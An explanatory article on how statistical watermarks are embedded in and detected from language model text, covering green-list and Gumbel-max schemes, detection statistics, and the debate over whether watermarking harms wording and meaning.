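# Where statistical watermarks sit in AI-generated text, and what they cost in quality

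## How is a statistical watermark put into text, and how is it found?

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a language model's word choices. It adds no label or invisible characters, and the text looks ordinary to a reader. Someone with the secret key can quickly calculate from the words how improbable those choices would be if the model had not used the key. Companies that run language models use watermarks so that a regulator, newspaper or researcher with access to the detector can later check whether a passage probably came from a particular model.

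There are ways to trace machine-written text without a watermark. Detection software such as Pangram looks for habits of style that are common in AI prose, and it needs no key. A company could also store everything its model writes and look passages up on request. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised two problems with such a database in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which he posted in November 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. Lookups might expose how other people use the system, and a match proves little when anyone would produce the same text, such as a list of the first hundred primes. A watermark needs no stored copies, but it can only be carried by the choice of words, so the explanation starts with how a model chooses a word.

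### How a language model picks the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Aaronson put the stock available to OpenAI's GPT models in 2022 at about 100,000. Inside the machine each token is a number: in the slides of Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the words "The capital of Germany is" become 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. The model takes in the numbers for the whole text so far, both the user's prompt and its own output, and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax then turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

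p(k) = exp(logit of k) / Σ exp(logit of i), summing over every token i in the vocabulary.

The result is the next-token distribution, a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Two settings usually reshape the distribution before the draw. Temperature divides every logit by a fixed number. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and favours the leading tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Take the opening "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), in which the company that makes the Claude models explains its own scheme. Suppose, with invented scores, that only three continuations are in play:

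| Next token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| grey | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| windy | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, here "overcast". This generally works badly. In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, the technology writer John Gruber (2026) describes the result as too predictable and prone to getting stuck, like a photograph with all the noise smoothed out.

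The other setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top-ranked group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to total 100%. With p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, "overcast" and "grey" together have 91%, so "windy" is dropped and the remaining two rise to 73% and 27%.

How much room for choice a distribution leaves has a standard measure, Shannon entropy:

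H = −Σ p log₂ p,

in bits, summing over the tokens. Consider a peaked case. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", suppose "Mathematica" has a probability of 97% and three rivals have 1% each. The entropy is 0.24 bits. Now a flat case: four tokens with 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits, the same as two tosses of a fair coin. The weather sentence falls between them, at 1.2 bits for temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to 0.64, and raising it to 2 lifts it to 1.47. The entropy of a position therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as on the sentence.

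### The green-list watermark

Most later papers take as their reference point the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), often called KGW. The paper starts with a crude version that is easy to analyse, in which the software bans a new random half of the vocabulary before each token. A writer who doesn't know about the bans will break them at about half of the tokens, so the chance of writing twelve tokens without a violation is 1 in 4,096. But the bans can badly harm the text. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", and half the time the rule would forbid it.

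Their working version replaces the ban with a nudge. For each new token the software goes through these steps:

1. The model processes the text so far and returns its logits.
2. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, takes in the secret key and the preceding token, or the preceding few. Its output seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
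4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
5. Softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them.

Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for the common setting δ = 2. In the weather sentence at temperature 1, suppose "grey" is on the green list and the other two words are on the red list. The logit of "grey" rises from 1 to 3, and its probability rises from 24.5% to 70.5%, while "overcast" falls from 66.5% to 26%. If "overcast" were the only green word instead, its probability would rise to 94%. Adding δ has little effect when one token already has almost all the probability. A red token that starts at 99.9% keeps about 99.3%, even if every other token is green.

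Whether a word is green depends on the token before it, because that token feeds the hash. "Grey" may be green after "and" and red after "very", so the watermark doesn't make the model favour a fixed set of words that a reader could learn to spot. It also means that the key holder can rebuild every list later from the text alone, without the prompt or running the model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used one preceding token in their experiments, but suggest two or three for a version with a secret key. A longer window makes it harder for an outsider to work out the lists, but each edited word then changes the lists for more of the words after it.

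Detection is a matter of counting. The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position, and checks whether the token that actually appears there is on it. Call the number of green tokens G and the number of tokens checked T. Text from someone with no knowledge of the lists should land on green at a rate of γ, give or take some luck, and the z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

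z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. A count of 110 gives z = 1.4, which is too weak to indicate a watermark, since about one unmarked text in eleven scores at least that high by chance. A count of 129 gives z = 4.1, which is above the detection threshold of z = 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues set. Unmarked text should exceed that threshold about three times in 100,000.

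They then had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, write watermarked 200-token continuations of about 500 passages of news-like web text, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The continuations held 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives z = 8.4, and 98.4% of them crossed the threshold. With δ at 1 the share fell to 76.7%, and with δ at 5 it reached 99.6%. None of the human-written comparison texts in these runs were flagged as watermarked.

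Detection depends as much on the length of the text as on the size of the nudge. For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of T. Text that is 80% green has a z of 8.4 at 200 tokens, 4.2 at 50 and only 3.0 at 25, so a marked sentence or two can easily fall below a threshold that a marked page far exceeds.

The test assumes that tokens are green independently of one another, so repeated phrases can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains another green token every time the name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore have the detector count each such pair only once. This also improves detection of watermarked text, because repeated phrases are usually predictable and add length without adding much signal.

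### The Gumbel-max watermark

Aaronson devised his own scheme at OpenAI in 2022, and the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype of it there. It leaves the logits unchanged and affects only how each token is drawn. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, describes the French AI company's own watermark in this family and explains the idea with coin tosses. A number generator that starts from a secret seed replaces the coin, and even numbers count as heads. The sequence looks exactly like real tosses, but anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. The chance that twelve real tosses would match the reproduced sequence is again 1 in 4,096.

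A language model's next word resembles a heavily loaded die with thousands of faces, so the rule for turning keyed numbers into a choice needs more care. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, Meta's version of the scheme, set it out as follows. A keyed function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and one candidate token, and returns a number R between 0 and 1. It does this for every candidate. Without the key these numbers are indistinguishable from uniform random ones. The software then picks the token for which

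R^(1/p)

is largest, where p is the probability that the model gave that token.

In the weather sentence at temperature 1, suppose the key gives R = 0.5 for "overcast", 0.9 for "grey" and 0.7 for "windy". Raising each R to the power 1/p gives 0.35, 0.65 and 0.02, so the rule picks "grey". After different preceding words, the key might give 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The results are then 0.72, 0.02 and 0.31, so the rule picks "overcast", even though "windy" has the highest R. An improbable token has a large 1/p, and a large power shrinks any number that is not very close to 1, so the token usually needs a very high R to be picked. Averaged over all possible keys, the rule picks each token with exactly the probability p that the model gave it. Schemes with this property are called distortion-free, whereas the green-list scheme, which shifts the probabilities, is a biased watermark.

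The detector recomputes R for each token that appears in the text. Chosen tokens tend to have high values, because high values helped them win. The score is

S = Σ −ln(1 − R),

summed over the text. A token with R = 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, one with R = 0.9 adds 2.3 and one with R = 0.99 adds 4.6. In unmarked text R is just a random number and each token adds 1 on average, so 200 tokens should score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. The exact distribution of S in unmarked text follows from this (it is a gamma distribution), and a detector can therefore fix its rate of false alarms in advance.

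Marked text scores higher by an amount that depends on the probabilities at each step. A chosen token that had a probability of 25% has an average R of 0.8 and adds about 2.1 to the sum on average. A token that was nearly certain would have been chosen whatever its R was, so its R averages about 0.5 and it adds about 1, the same as a token in unmarked text. If each of the 200 positions had four equally likely tokens, the expected score would be about 417. In practice, marked prose scores somewhere between 200 and 417.

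Much of the recent work on this family concerns the detector. Sander and colleagues use a smaller model to estimate the entropy at each position, then give the uncertain positions more weight in the sum. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a different score and proves that it is close to the best any scheme can do without consulting the model, under the simplifying assumption that the next-token distributions are independent draws from a common source. In Mistral's tests on 256-token responses, its detector caught 91 to 95% of the marked ones at a target false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

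At temperature 0, the green-list scheme can still mark text but Gumbel-max cannot. Gumbel-max replaces the random draw that picks each token, and at temperature 0 there is no draw because the top token has a probability of 1. The green-list scheme adds δ, which can still change which token scores highest. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested it without random sampling, using beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. They detected 99.2% of the texts, compared with 98.4% under ordinary sampling at the same settings.

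With a single key, Gumbel-max always produces the same answer to the same prompt, so both TextSeal and Mistral's system rotate among several keys to restore variety. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, also replaces the randomness in the draw. It runs a keyed tournament among candidate tokens, and the winner goes into the text.

### From papers to products

Google has watermarked the output of its Gemini models with SynthID-Text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), and European law has since pushed its competitors to do the same. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026). In August Anthropic,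 citing the Act, announced that Claude would carry a version of SynthID-Text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI followed in October with a narrower plan, which covers ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex inside the EU and lets API customers opt in, according to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Anthropic said the method "does not have any practical impact on the quality" of Claude's answers. Gruber objected, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), that any such scheme must sometimes promote a worse word over a better one. He had described green and red lists, which do shift the odds, while Claude's scheme changes only the source of the randomness. Aaronson replied, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, that there was never a single original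 text to spoil, since every response was already one random draw from a huge number of about equally good ones. In a follow-up, Gruber accepted that this randomness improves the prose, but he still thought it "highly unlikely" that a detectable signal could leave the meaning alone. He said the crux of his case was Anthropic's claim that the choice between "overcast" and "grey" makes little difference to the reader in most circumstances.

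## Which tokens carry the signal, and which bear the damage?

Sometimes several words would do, as with "overcast" and "grey", but in much of a text only one will. Kirchenbauer and colleagues opened their paper with two such sequences: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and a stock line of C code that adds up an array. After the first few tokens, the rest is nearly determined. They saw two problems with watermarking such text. People and models will complete it in much the same way, so the words can't reveal who wrote them. And pushing the model off the expected completion to leave a mark puts an odd token where only one belongs. For the green-list scheme, one formula measures both problems.

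### What the boost does to the green share

Take a single position, and let g be the probability that all the green tokens hold between them before the software adds δ. The red tokens hold 1 − g. Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, so the green tokens now weigh e^δ·g, the red ones still weigh 1 − g, and the total is 1 + (e^δ − 1)·g. Dividing the green weight by the total gives the new green share:

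g′ = e^δ·g / (1 + (e^δ − 1)·g).

*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a lemma. The result is exact for any distribution and depends only on g, not on how many tokens share it.

The gain, g′ − g, is zero when g is 0, because there is no green token to promote, and when g is 1, because there is no red token to demote. With δ = 2, the gain peaks at 46 percentage points when g is about 0.27, and it is still 38 points at g = 0.5. The strength of the signal therefore depends on which values of g are most common.

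With γ = 0.5, the random lists put g at 0.5 on average at every position, but the effect of the boost depends on how the probability is distributed. When it is spread thinly over hundreds of tokens, g is close to 0.5 every time, and the boost lifts it to 0.881. Suppose instead that one token holds 0.98 and the remaining 0.02 is spread evenly over many others. Half the time the favourite is green, and the boost lifts g from 0.99 to 0.999. The other half of the time it is red, and the boost lifts g from 0.01 to 0.069. The average after the boost is 0.534, only slightly better than chance.

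When γ is 0.5, a text of T such positions has an average z of 2(g′ − 0.5)√T. Reaching the usual threshold of 4 takes 4/(g′ − 0.5)² tokens, which is 28 tokens at flat positions or about 3,450 at peaked ones. About half of all texts at those lengths would still score below the threshold, because 4 is only the average. The table gives the same calculation for positions in between, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and the leftover probability spread evenly. Its last three columns show how often the software draws something other than the favourite.

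| Favourite's probability | Average green share after boost | Tokens for an average z of 4 | Chance of another token, before | After, on average | After, if the favourite is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favourite (flat) | 88.1% | 28 | – | – | – |
| 50% | 83.4% | 36 | 50% | 58.5% | 80.7% |
| 75% | 74.7% | 66 | 25% | 37.1% | 58.3% |
| 90% | 63.6% | 215 | 10% | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| 98% | 53.4% | 3,450 | 2% | 4.5% | 7.9% |
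| 99.9% | 50.2% | 1.2 million | 0.1% | 0.24% | 0.42% |

At most positions, one token is the clear favourite. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), which proposes two distortion-free watermarks for predictable text, reports that about 90% of the next-token distributions from popular open models gave one token more than half the probability. The room for a watermark signal at these positions shrinks as the favourite's probability rises, from enough for a strong signal at 60% to almost none at 99%.

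Real passages mix the two kinds of position. Suppose a text of 200 tokens has 40 flat positions and 160 where the favourite token has 98% of the probability. The 40 flat positions supply about 15.2 more green tokens than chance would, and the other 160 supply about 5.4 more. So a fifth of the text supplies nearly three quarters of the excess. The average z for the whole text is only 2.9, because the 160 positions add much random variation but few extra green tokens. If the detector counted only the 40 flat positions, the average z would be 4.8. Selective schemes such as SWEET, from *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), use this idea.

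The flat-case figure of 88.1% is an upper limit, because the formula curves downward and any variation in g from one list to the next pulls the average green share below its value at g = γ. Wang and colleagues still use the flat value as an approximation for whole texts. They report a close fit between predicted and observed green rates across several models and three text collections (R² of at least 0.98), but the slope of their fitted line was free to vary, so the fit tests whether the two rates rise together, not whether they are equal. The rates differed in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment with the small model OPT-1.3B at the same γ and δ, where the average was 159.5 green tokens per 200 instead of the 176 expected at 88.1%.

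### What the boost costs

At the peaked position, the model still picks its favourite token most of the time. If the favourite is green, the boost lowers the chance of picking a different token from 2% to 1.1%. If it is red, that chance rises to 7.9%. The average is 4.5%, more than double the original rate.

At the 160 peaked positions in the 200-token example, the watermark gives the detector about five extra green tokens but raises the number of improbable tokens from about 3.2 to about 7.2. At the 40 flat positions, the boost changes which token appears, but the new token was as likely as the one it replaced.

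These risks vary by word. If the hash uses only the preceding token, a key that makes "Obama" red after "Barack" does so in every document, so the model runs the 8% risk whenever it writes the name. With a key that makes "Obama" green there, the risk would be almost zero.

The table also shows that the favourite loses the most probability, in absolute terms, when it starts at around 75%. There the chance of another token rises by 12 points, against 2.5 points for a favourite at 98%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the same pattern for perplexity, which the watermark harms only between two extremes. When all tokens are equally likely, the random lists leave them equally likely on average, so perplexity does not change. When one token has all the probability, the boost can't change anything. They also prove a limit on the harm in terms of surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability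 that the unmarked model gave to a token. The watermark can multiply the average surprise at a position by at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ, which is 4.2 at the usual settings.

The middle rows are harder to interpret than the bottom ones. When a model gives one token a 98% probability, a substitute is likely to look like a mistake, such as a broken name or a missing bracket. At 75%, the alternatives may be harmless synonyms or different dates, and the probabilities alone don't show which.

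Another common measure of damage seems at first to point the other way. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a token's marked and unmarked probability, taken over the tokens that the marked model writes. At a single position it equals

δ·g′ − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)·g),

which is the formula that Wang and colleagues give, with the actual green share g in place of their approximation γ. It comes to 0.33 at the flat position and averages 0.04 at the peaked one, so by this measure the flat position changes eight times as much. The divergence registers every shift in the odds, including shifts between words that would serve equally well, so a high value doesn't imply a visible error. It is more telling as a price for evidence. Reaching z = 4 on flat positions costs a total divergence of about 9. On peaked positions it costs about 143.

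Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran one experiment in which nearly all the text was poorly suited to carrying a watermark. They put 50,000 trivia questions to two models, FLAN-UL2 and BLOOMZ, whose answers were mostly five to ten tokens long. The watermarked answers had an average z-score of 0.40 for one model and 0.26 for the other, far too low for detection. But the share of exactly correct answers still fell, from 37.4% to 33.6% for FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BLOOMZ. They had expected a small loss, and they describe the setup as something of a worst case. It is one in the sense that the models always took the top-scoring token, so the watermark could either do nothing or replace the model's first choice.

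In that set-up, which has no random sampling, a green token can overtake a red favourite only if its probability before the boost is at least e^−2, or 13.5%, of the favourite's. A favourite with a probability above 88% therefore always wins, so the lost points came from answers where the model favoured the right token but was uncertain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that when a model has no information about the answer, the boost is as likely to push it towards the truth as away from it. But when it has partial information, pushing it away from its first choice usually lowers accuracy.

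With random sampling, even tokens the model is very confident about are at risk, and code shows this most clearly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CATMARK*, tested a 14-billion-parameter coding model on the HumanEval programming benchmark. With the green-list watermark on every token, 74.4% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 82.3% under a selective scheme that leaves predictable tokens alone. When the model writes, the two schemes differ only in which tokens they mark, so the eight-point gap comes largely from the boosts at predictable positions. Code and mathematics have more such positions than web prose, according to *WaterMod* (2025).

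### The spike-entropy bound

Real distributions rarely match either of these two simple shapes. To estimate how many green tokens a real text should contain, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed a measure of spread that tracks the watermark's strength, and Shannon entropy tracks it poorly. Suppose again that one token has 98% of the probability. If two other tokens share the remaining 2%, the entropy is 0.16 bits, and if 50,000 tokens share it, the entropy is 0.45 bits. The green share after the boost is about 53% in both cases.

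Their replacement is the spike entropy:

S(p, m) = Σ p_k / (1 + m·p_k), summing over every token k in the vocabulary.

The denominator shrinks the contribution of large probabilities and hardly touches small ones, so one big spike gives a low total. The constant m, which they call the modulus, depends on the watermark's settings:

m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ).

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.762. The spike entropy is then 0.568 when one token is certain and approaches 1 when the probability is spread thinly over the vocabulary.

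The bound they prove is that the chance of a green token at a position is at least

[γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)] · S,

or 0.881 × S at these settings. At the lower extreme this gives 0.881 × 0.568 = 0.5, which is just the rate of unmarked text. At the upper extreme it gives the 88.1% of the flat case. In between it is cautious. For the favourite at 98%, S is 0.581, and the bound guarantees a green share of 51.2%, where the exact calculation gives 53.4%.

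The bound is conservative because of one step in its proof. The proof puts one token on the green list and fills the other places at random. The token's boosted probability then depends on the total probability of the other green tokens. This dependence is convex, so averaging over the other tokens first can only lower the result. The proof does this averaging, which treats all the other tokens as equally likely, so the bound is less accurate when their probabilities differ.

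The bound for a whole text is a sum over positions, so it depends only on the text's average spike entropy. The average across the 500 or so OPT-1.3B texts was 0.807, which gives a minimum of 142.2 green tokens in 200. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5. Even at the minimum, the detector should catch at least 98.6% of texts with average spike entropy, and it caught 98.4% of all the texts, including predictable ones. It caught all 375 texts that remained after they removed the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, which were the most predictable.

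They printed some of those misses. In one, a news story about a sports team's run to the finals, both the marked and unmarked continuations match the human-written original word for word until the last few characters of the printed excerpt. The model was evidently reciting a text from its training data. The spike entropy was 0.58, close to the floor, and z was −1.13, which means about 92 green tokens where chance would give 100. Another miss, with a z of 2.4, was an ice hockey report made up largely of scores and time stamps. They attribute such failures to memorised text and fixed templates.

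*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the bound to text that is predictable throughout. For modelled passages with an average spike entropy of 0.608, the paper obtains about 107 green tokens in 200, so the plain detector misses about 84% of marked texts at a lenient threshold of z = 2. This figure is closer to a maximum than to the minimum the paper presents it as, because the bound gives the fewest green tokens to be expected, and the OPT texts held 17 more than that. The miss rate on real text of this kind should be lower, though the detector will still often miss samples with only a few green tokens to spare.

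### The same dependence in Gumbel-max

Gumbel-max leaves the probabilities unchanged, but its signal comes from the same positions. Each token adds −ln(1 − R) to the score, where R is the token's keyed number, and unmarked text averages 1 per token. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) derives the average amount a marked token adds when the model gave it probability p. If 1/p is a whole number, this average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + p. A token with probability 0.5 adds 1.5 on average, one with probability 0.01 adds 5.2, and one with probability 0.98 adds only 1.013.

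From this they derive a bound on the expected score of a marked text of T tokens:

E(S) ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1)·H, with H = −Σ p_t ln p_t.

Here p_t is the probability of the token that appeared at position t, and π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645. Marked text therefore scores at least 0.645 times H above T, the score of unmarked text. If every token was certain, H is 0 and marked text scores the same as unmarked text.

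They call H the entropy of the completion, and Sander and colleagues repeat the bound under the same name, but H counts only the chosen token at each position, while Shannon entropy would sum over all the candidates. The term −p ln p grows as p falls from 1 to about 0.37 and then shrinks, so the bound is weak at very open positions, where the signal is strongest. For a choice among four equally likely tokens, it guarantees an average score of 1.22, while the true average is 2.08. Stopping the published proof one step earlier gives a tighter bound, with 1 − p_t in place of −p_t ln p_t, which guarantees 1.48 in the same case. Averaged over the model's own draws, 1 − p_t is the chance that two independent draws at that position would differ.

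The signal is spread unevenly across tokens, as the detector built by Sander and colleagues shows. It weights tokens by entropy, so the most predictable tokens in a text count a tenth as much as the least predictable. Compared with weighting all tokens equally on the same text, this reduced the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score as high, by a factor of about 20 when a compressed model of 0.8 billion parameters estimated the entropy. The reduction was a factor of about 2,500 when the estimates came from the 27-billion-parameter model that had written the text.

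The damage column of the table is different for this family. Gumbel-max is distortion-free, so an unlikely token that had a 2% chance of being chosen still has a 2% chance, averaged over keys.

### Why a predictable span can hardly be marked

Low-entropy positions contribute little watermark signal in a longer text. A span made up entirely of them, such as a line from a famous speech, faces a stricter limit under every scheme.

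Suppose one wording dominates the span. For any given key, the detector either flags that wording or doesn't, and it can't take into account who wrote it. A detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand flags it under no more than one key in a thousand. In all other cases, the only way for the model's output to be flagged is for the model to write something else. It follows that

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + chance that the marked model departs from the dominant wording.

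Without a watermark, a model reproducing a 20-token quotation, with each token at a probability of 99.9%, misquotes it 2.0% of the time. A distortion-free watermark doesn't change that rate, so no detector can identify the marked quotation more than 2.1% of the time. The green-list scheme at δ = 2 raises the misquotation rate to 4.6% and the detection limit to 4.7%. The watermark can become easier to detect in this span only if the model misquotes more often, so the two problems that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described are a single trade-off here.

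Results for single tokens agree. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) derives the best possible detection rate for one token, which is no better than chance when the token is certain. As the token becomes less predictable, the rate rises to about 75% if the key supplies one random bit, and higher if it supplies more.

Cryptographers face the same obstacle with watermarks that are provably undetectable without the key. Many of these watermarks steer the text to agree with a hidden, random-looking codeword. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out that a single fixed token can't reliably be made to match such a codeword, so every predictable position introduces errors into it. Earlier schemes that were both undetectable and able to survive scattered word changes needed a substantial share of the tokens to have an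 entropy that grows with the size of the vocabulary. Mazor and colleagues reduce the requirement to one bit for each token in that share, regardless of vocabulary size. One bit is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens, and a position where one token has a 98% probability falls well short of that.

A predictable span is less of a problem inside a longer text. If the surrounding prose has enough positions where several tokens are plausible, the whole passage can still cross the detection threshold. A detector can flag an essay that contains a quotation, but it can't determine whether the model or a person supplied the quoted line.

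## Are the tokens that carry the signal unimportant to the meaning?

A watermark's signal is concentrated where the model is uncertain about the next token. Defenders often add that the choice of token hardly matters in those places. Anthropic gives the fullest version of this argument. It writes that its mark uses "low-stakes choices", like the one between "overcast" and "grey", and that a page of text contains many of them. The key can't push Claude into a word it would not have considered, such as "nubilous", an obscure synonym for both. Where only one word is right, as after "Principia" or "2 + 2 =", the mark can't affect the choice. It is therefore sparser in factual passages and in code, where it falls on arbitrary wording such as comments. When Claude only corrects the grammar of someone else's essay, only the corrections can carry the mark. In an illustration from Every, eight words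 in a 55-word paragraph have a ready substitute, such as "solid" for "strong".

This argument overlooks positions where several words are likely and the choice between them matters a great deal. It assumes that either the model is nearly sure of the one right word, so the mark does nothing, or several words would do equally well. The tournament method that Claude's mark adapts works from the candidates' probabilities, the key and the last few tokens, none of which shows whether the candidates are two adjectives or two verdicts in a trial. So "low-stakes" describes the text that models happen to write, and the method does not ensure it.

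### Are two words ever interchangeable?

John Gruber objects in Daring Fireball that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" express the same general sentiment, but he wants the better sentence every time. In a follow-up, he compares good prose to program code, where exactness is always better than imprecision. Sloppy code fails to run, but readers make sense of sloppy prose without complaint, so in his view a lack of complaints proves little. He also quotes a 1977 interview in which Jorge Luis Borges said that "regal" is not exactly "kingly", and that a poem about the Holy Ghost would differ from one about the Holy Spirit.

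The 404 Media article *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* (2026) makes the same complaint with a more awkward example, a pair of sample answers from Google's SynthID study, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing". The two are medically different, since a patient in respiratory failure may still be breathing.

Gruber is right about synonyms, at least if tone counts as part of meaning. But a watermark harms the prose only if it replaces better words with worse ones more often than the reverse. In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* (2026), Goedecke describes a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20%. With or without a distortion-free mark, "grey" appears 20% of the time. Gruber's friend Daniel Jalkut argues in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that steering from one acceptable candidate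 to another is as likely to improve the writing as to diminish it. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that some critics take "there are two possible continuations" to imply that the two mean the same thing.

These replies all rest on the odds of each word staying the same, so they would work equally well if every word choice mattered greatly to the meaning. Anthropic makes this argument too, but mixes it with a weaker one, that the choices are low-stakes. Gruber's point about synonyms refutes only the weaker argument.

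Jalkut's version holds for a distortion-free scheme, but a green-list scheme shifts probability, on average, from the model's most likely words to less likely ones. If the model's ranking reflects quality at all, the resulting word changes will worsen the text more often than they improve it.

### Three choices with the same entropy

Entropy has no term for what follows from the choice. Take three invented sentences, each with two candidates at 70% and 30%:

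- "The two samples were" is followed by "almost" or "nearly" (identical).
- "She read the letter twice and began to" is followed by "cry" or "laugh".
- "The bridge opened in" is followed by "1931" or "1932", for an obscure bridge, with each year a single token.

The entropy is 0.88 bits in all three, and the watermark affects them equally. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the green-list scheme produces a green token 67.6% of the time, instead of 50%. Under Gumbel-max, the token adds about 1.45 to the detector's score on average, compared with 1 for an unmarked token. The choice about the heroine's tears therefore contributes as much to detection, on average, as the choice of "almost".

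The green-list boost also has the same effect on the words. Averaged over keys, it lowers the more likely token's probability from 70% to 64.6%. That probability falls to 24% if the key makes the token red and its rival green, and rises to 94.5% if the colours are swapped. A distortion-free scheme keeps the average at 70%.

How much this affects quality depends on the sentence. "Almost" and "nearly" are very close in meaning, so a few more uses of "nearly" will bother hardly anyone. The idle-wording argument applies to positions like this one.

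In the letter example, neither "laugh" nor "cry" is a mistake, but the rest of the story depends on which one the model picks. A key that makes "laugh" green and "cry" red after "to" can do so in every story, just as it can always give "Obama" the same color after "Barack". Whenever the model would otherwise pick "cry" 70% of the time and "laugh" 30%, the heroine then laughs 76% of the time. That changes how the model writes characters, even if no single story is worse. Under a distortion-free scheme, she still laughs 30% of the time on average.

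A character's name works the same way, as does the choice to open an essay on rent control with tenants or landlords. The first mention of the name can carry a lot of signal because many names are plausible, but later mentions carry almost none because the story has already fixed it. The signal is therefore concentrated in the consequential choice, which is close to the opposite of what the idle-wording argument predicts.

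The bridge example is different because only one year is correct, and the model splits its probability between two. Suppose its probabilities are well calibrated, so that over many such questions the 70% candidate is right 70% of the time and the 30% candidate is right the rest. Ordinary sampling then gives the correct year in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. The green-list boost reduces that to 55.9%, while a distortion-free watermark leaves it at 58% on average. Always choosing the more likely year would give 70%, so random sampling lowers accuracy by 12 points and the boost lowers it by about two more.

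Anthropic's remark that factual passages carry less of the mark therefore applies to facts the model knows. A date the model is guessing at leaves room for the watermark, and a confident-sounding but invented passage about an obscure subject may carry as much signal as a short story.

### How much of the entropy is wording?

There is an exact way to state what the two sides disagree about. Sort the candidate words into groups, so that words in one group mean the same thing in that sentence. The chain rule for entropy then splits the total into two parts:

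H = H(which group) + Σ P(group) · H(which word, within that group).

This equality holds for any choice of groups. The sum on the right is the idle part, the uncertainty about wording once the meaning is settled. For example, if the next word after "The wreck lies at the bottom of the" is "ocean" or "sea" with probability 40% each and "lake" with probability 20%, the total entropy is 1.52 bits. If "ocean" and "sea" form one group, the choice between that group and "lake" accounts for 0.72 bits and the choice between "ocean" and "sea" accounts for the other 0.80, so slightly more than half of the entropy at this position is wording.

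All 0.88 bits fall within one group for "almost" and "nearly", but none do for "cry" and "laugh". The model's probabilities determine the total number of bits, but a reader has to judge from the words' meanings how many fall within a group. Gruber would put nearly every word in its own group, so the number of bits within groups would be close to zero everywhere. Anthropic's examples imply broad groups.

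The split should also vary with the kind of text. Anthropic notes that a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word of it. The source text has already settled most of the meaning, so most of the remaining uncertainty should be about wording. In an open-ended story, more of the uncertainty is about what happens. The split may also vary between languages. Gruber passes on a suggestion from the translator Kirk McElhearn that English might be easier to fingerprint than French because it has so many pairs of near-synonyms. For example, Gruber's sentences about the chance and the opportunity would both become the same French sentence. In these terms, McElhearn's conjecture is that English has more entropy within groups.

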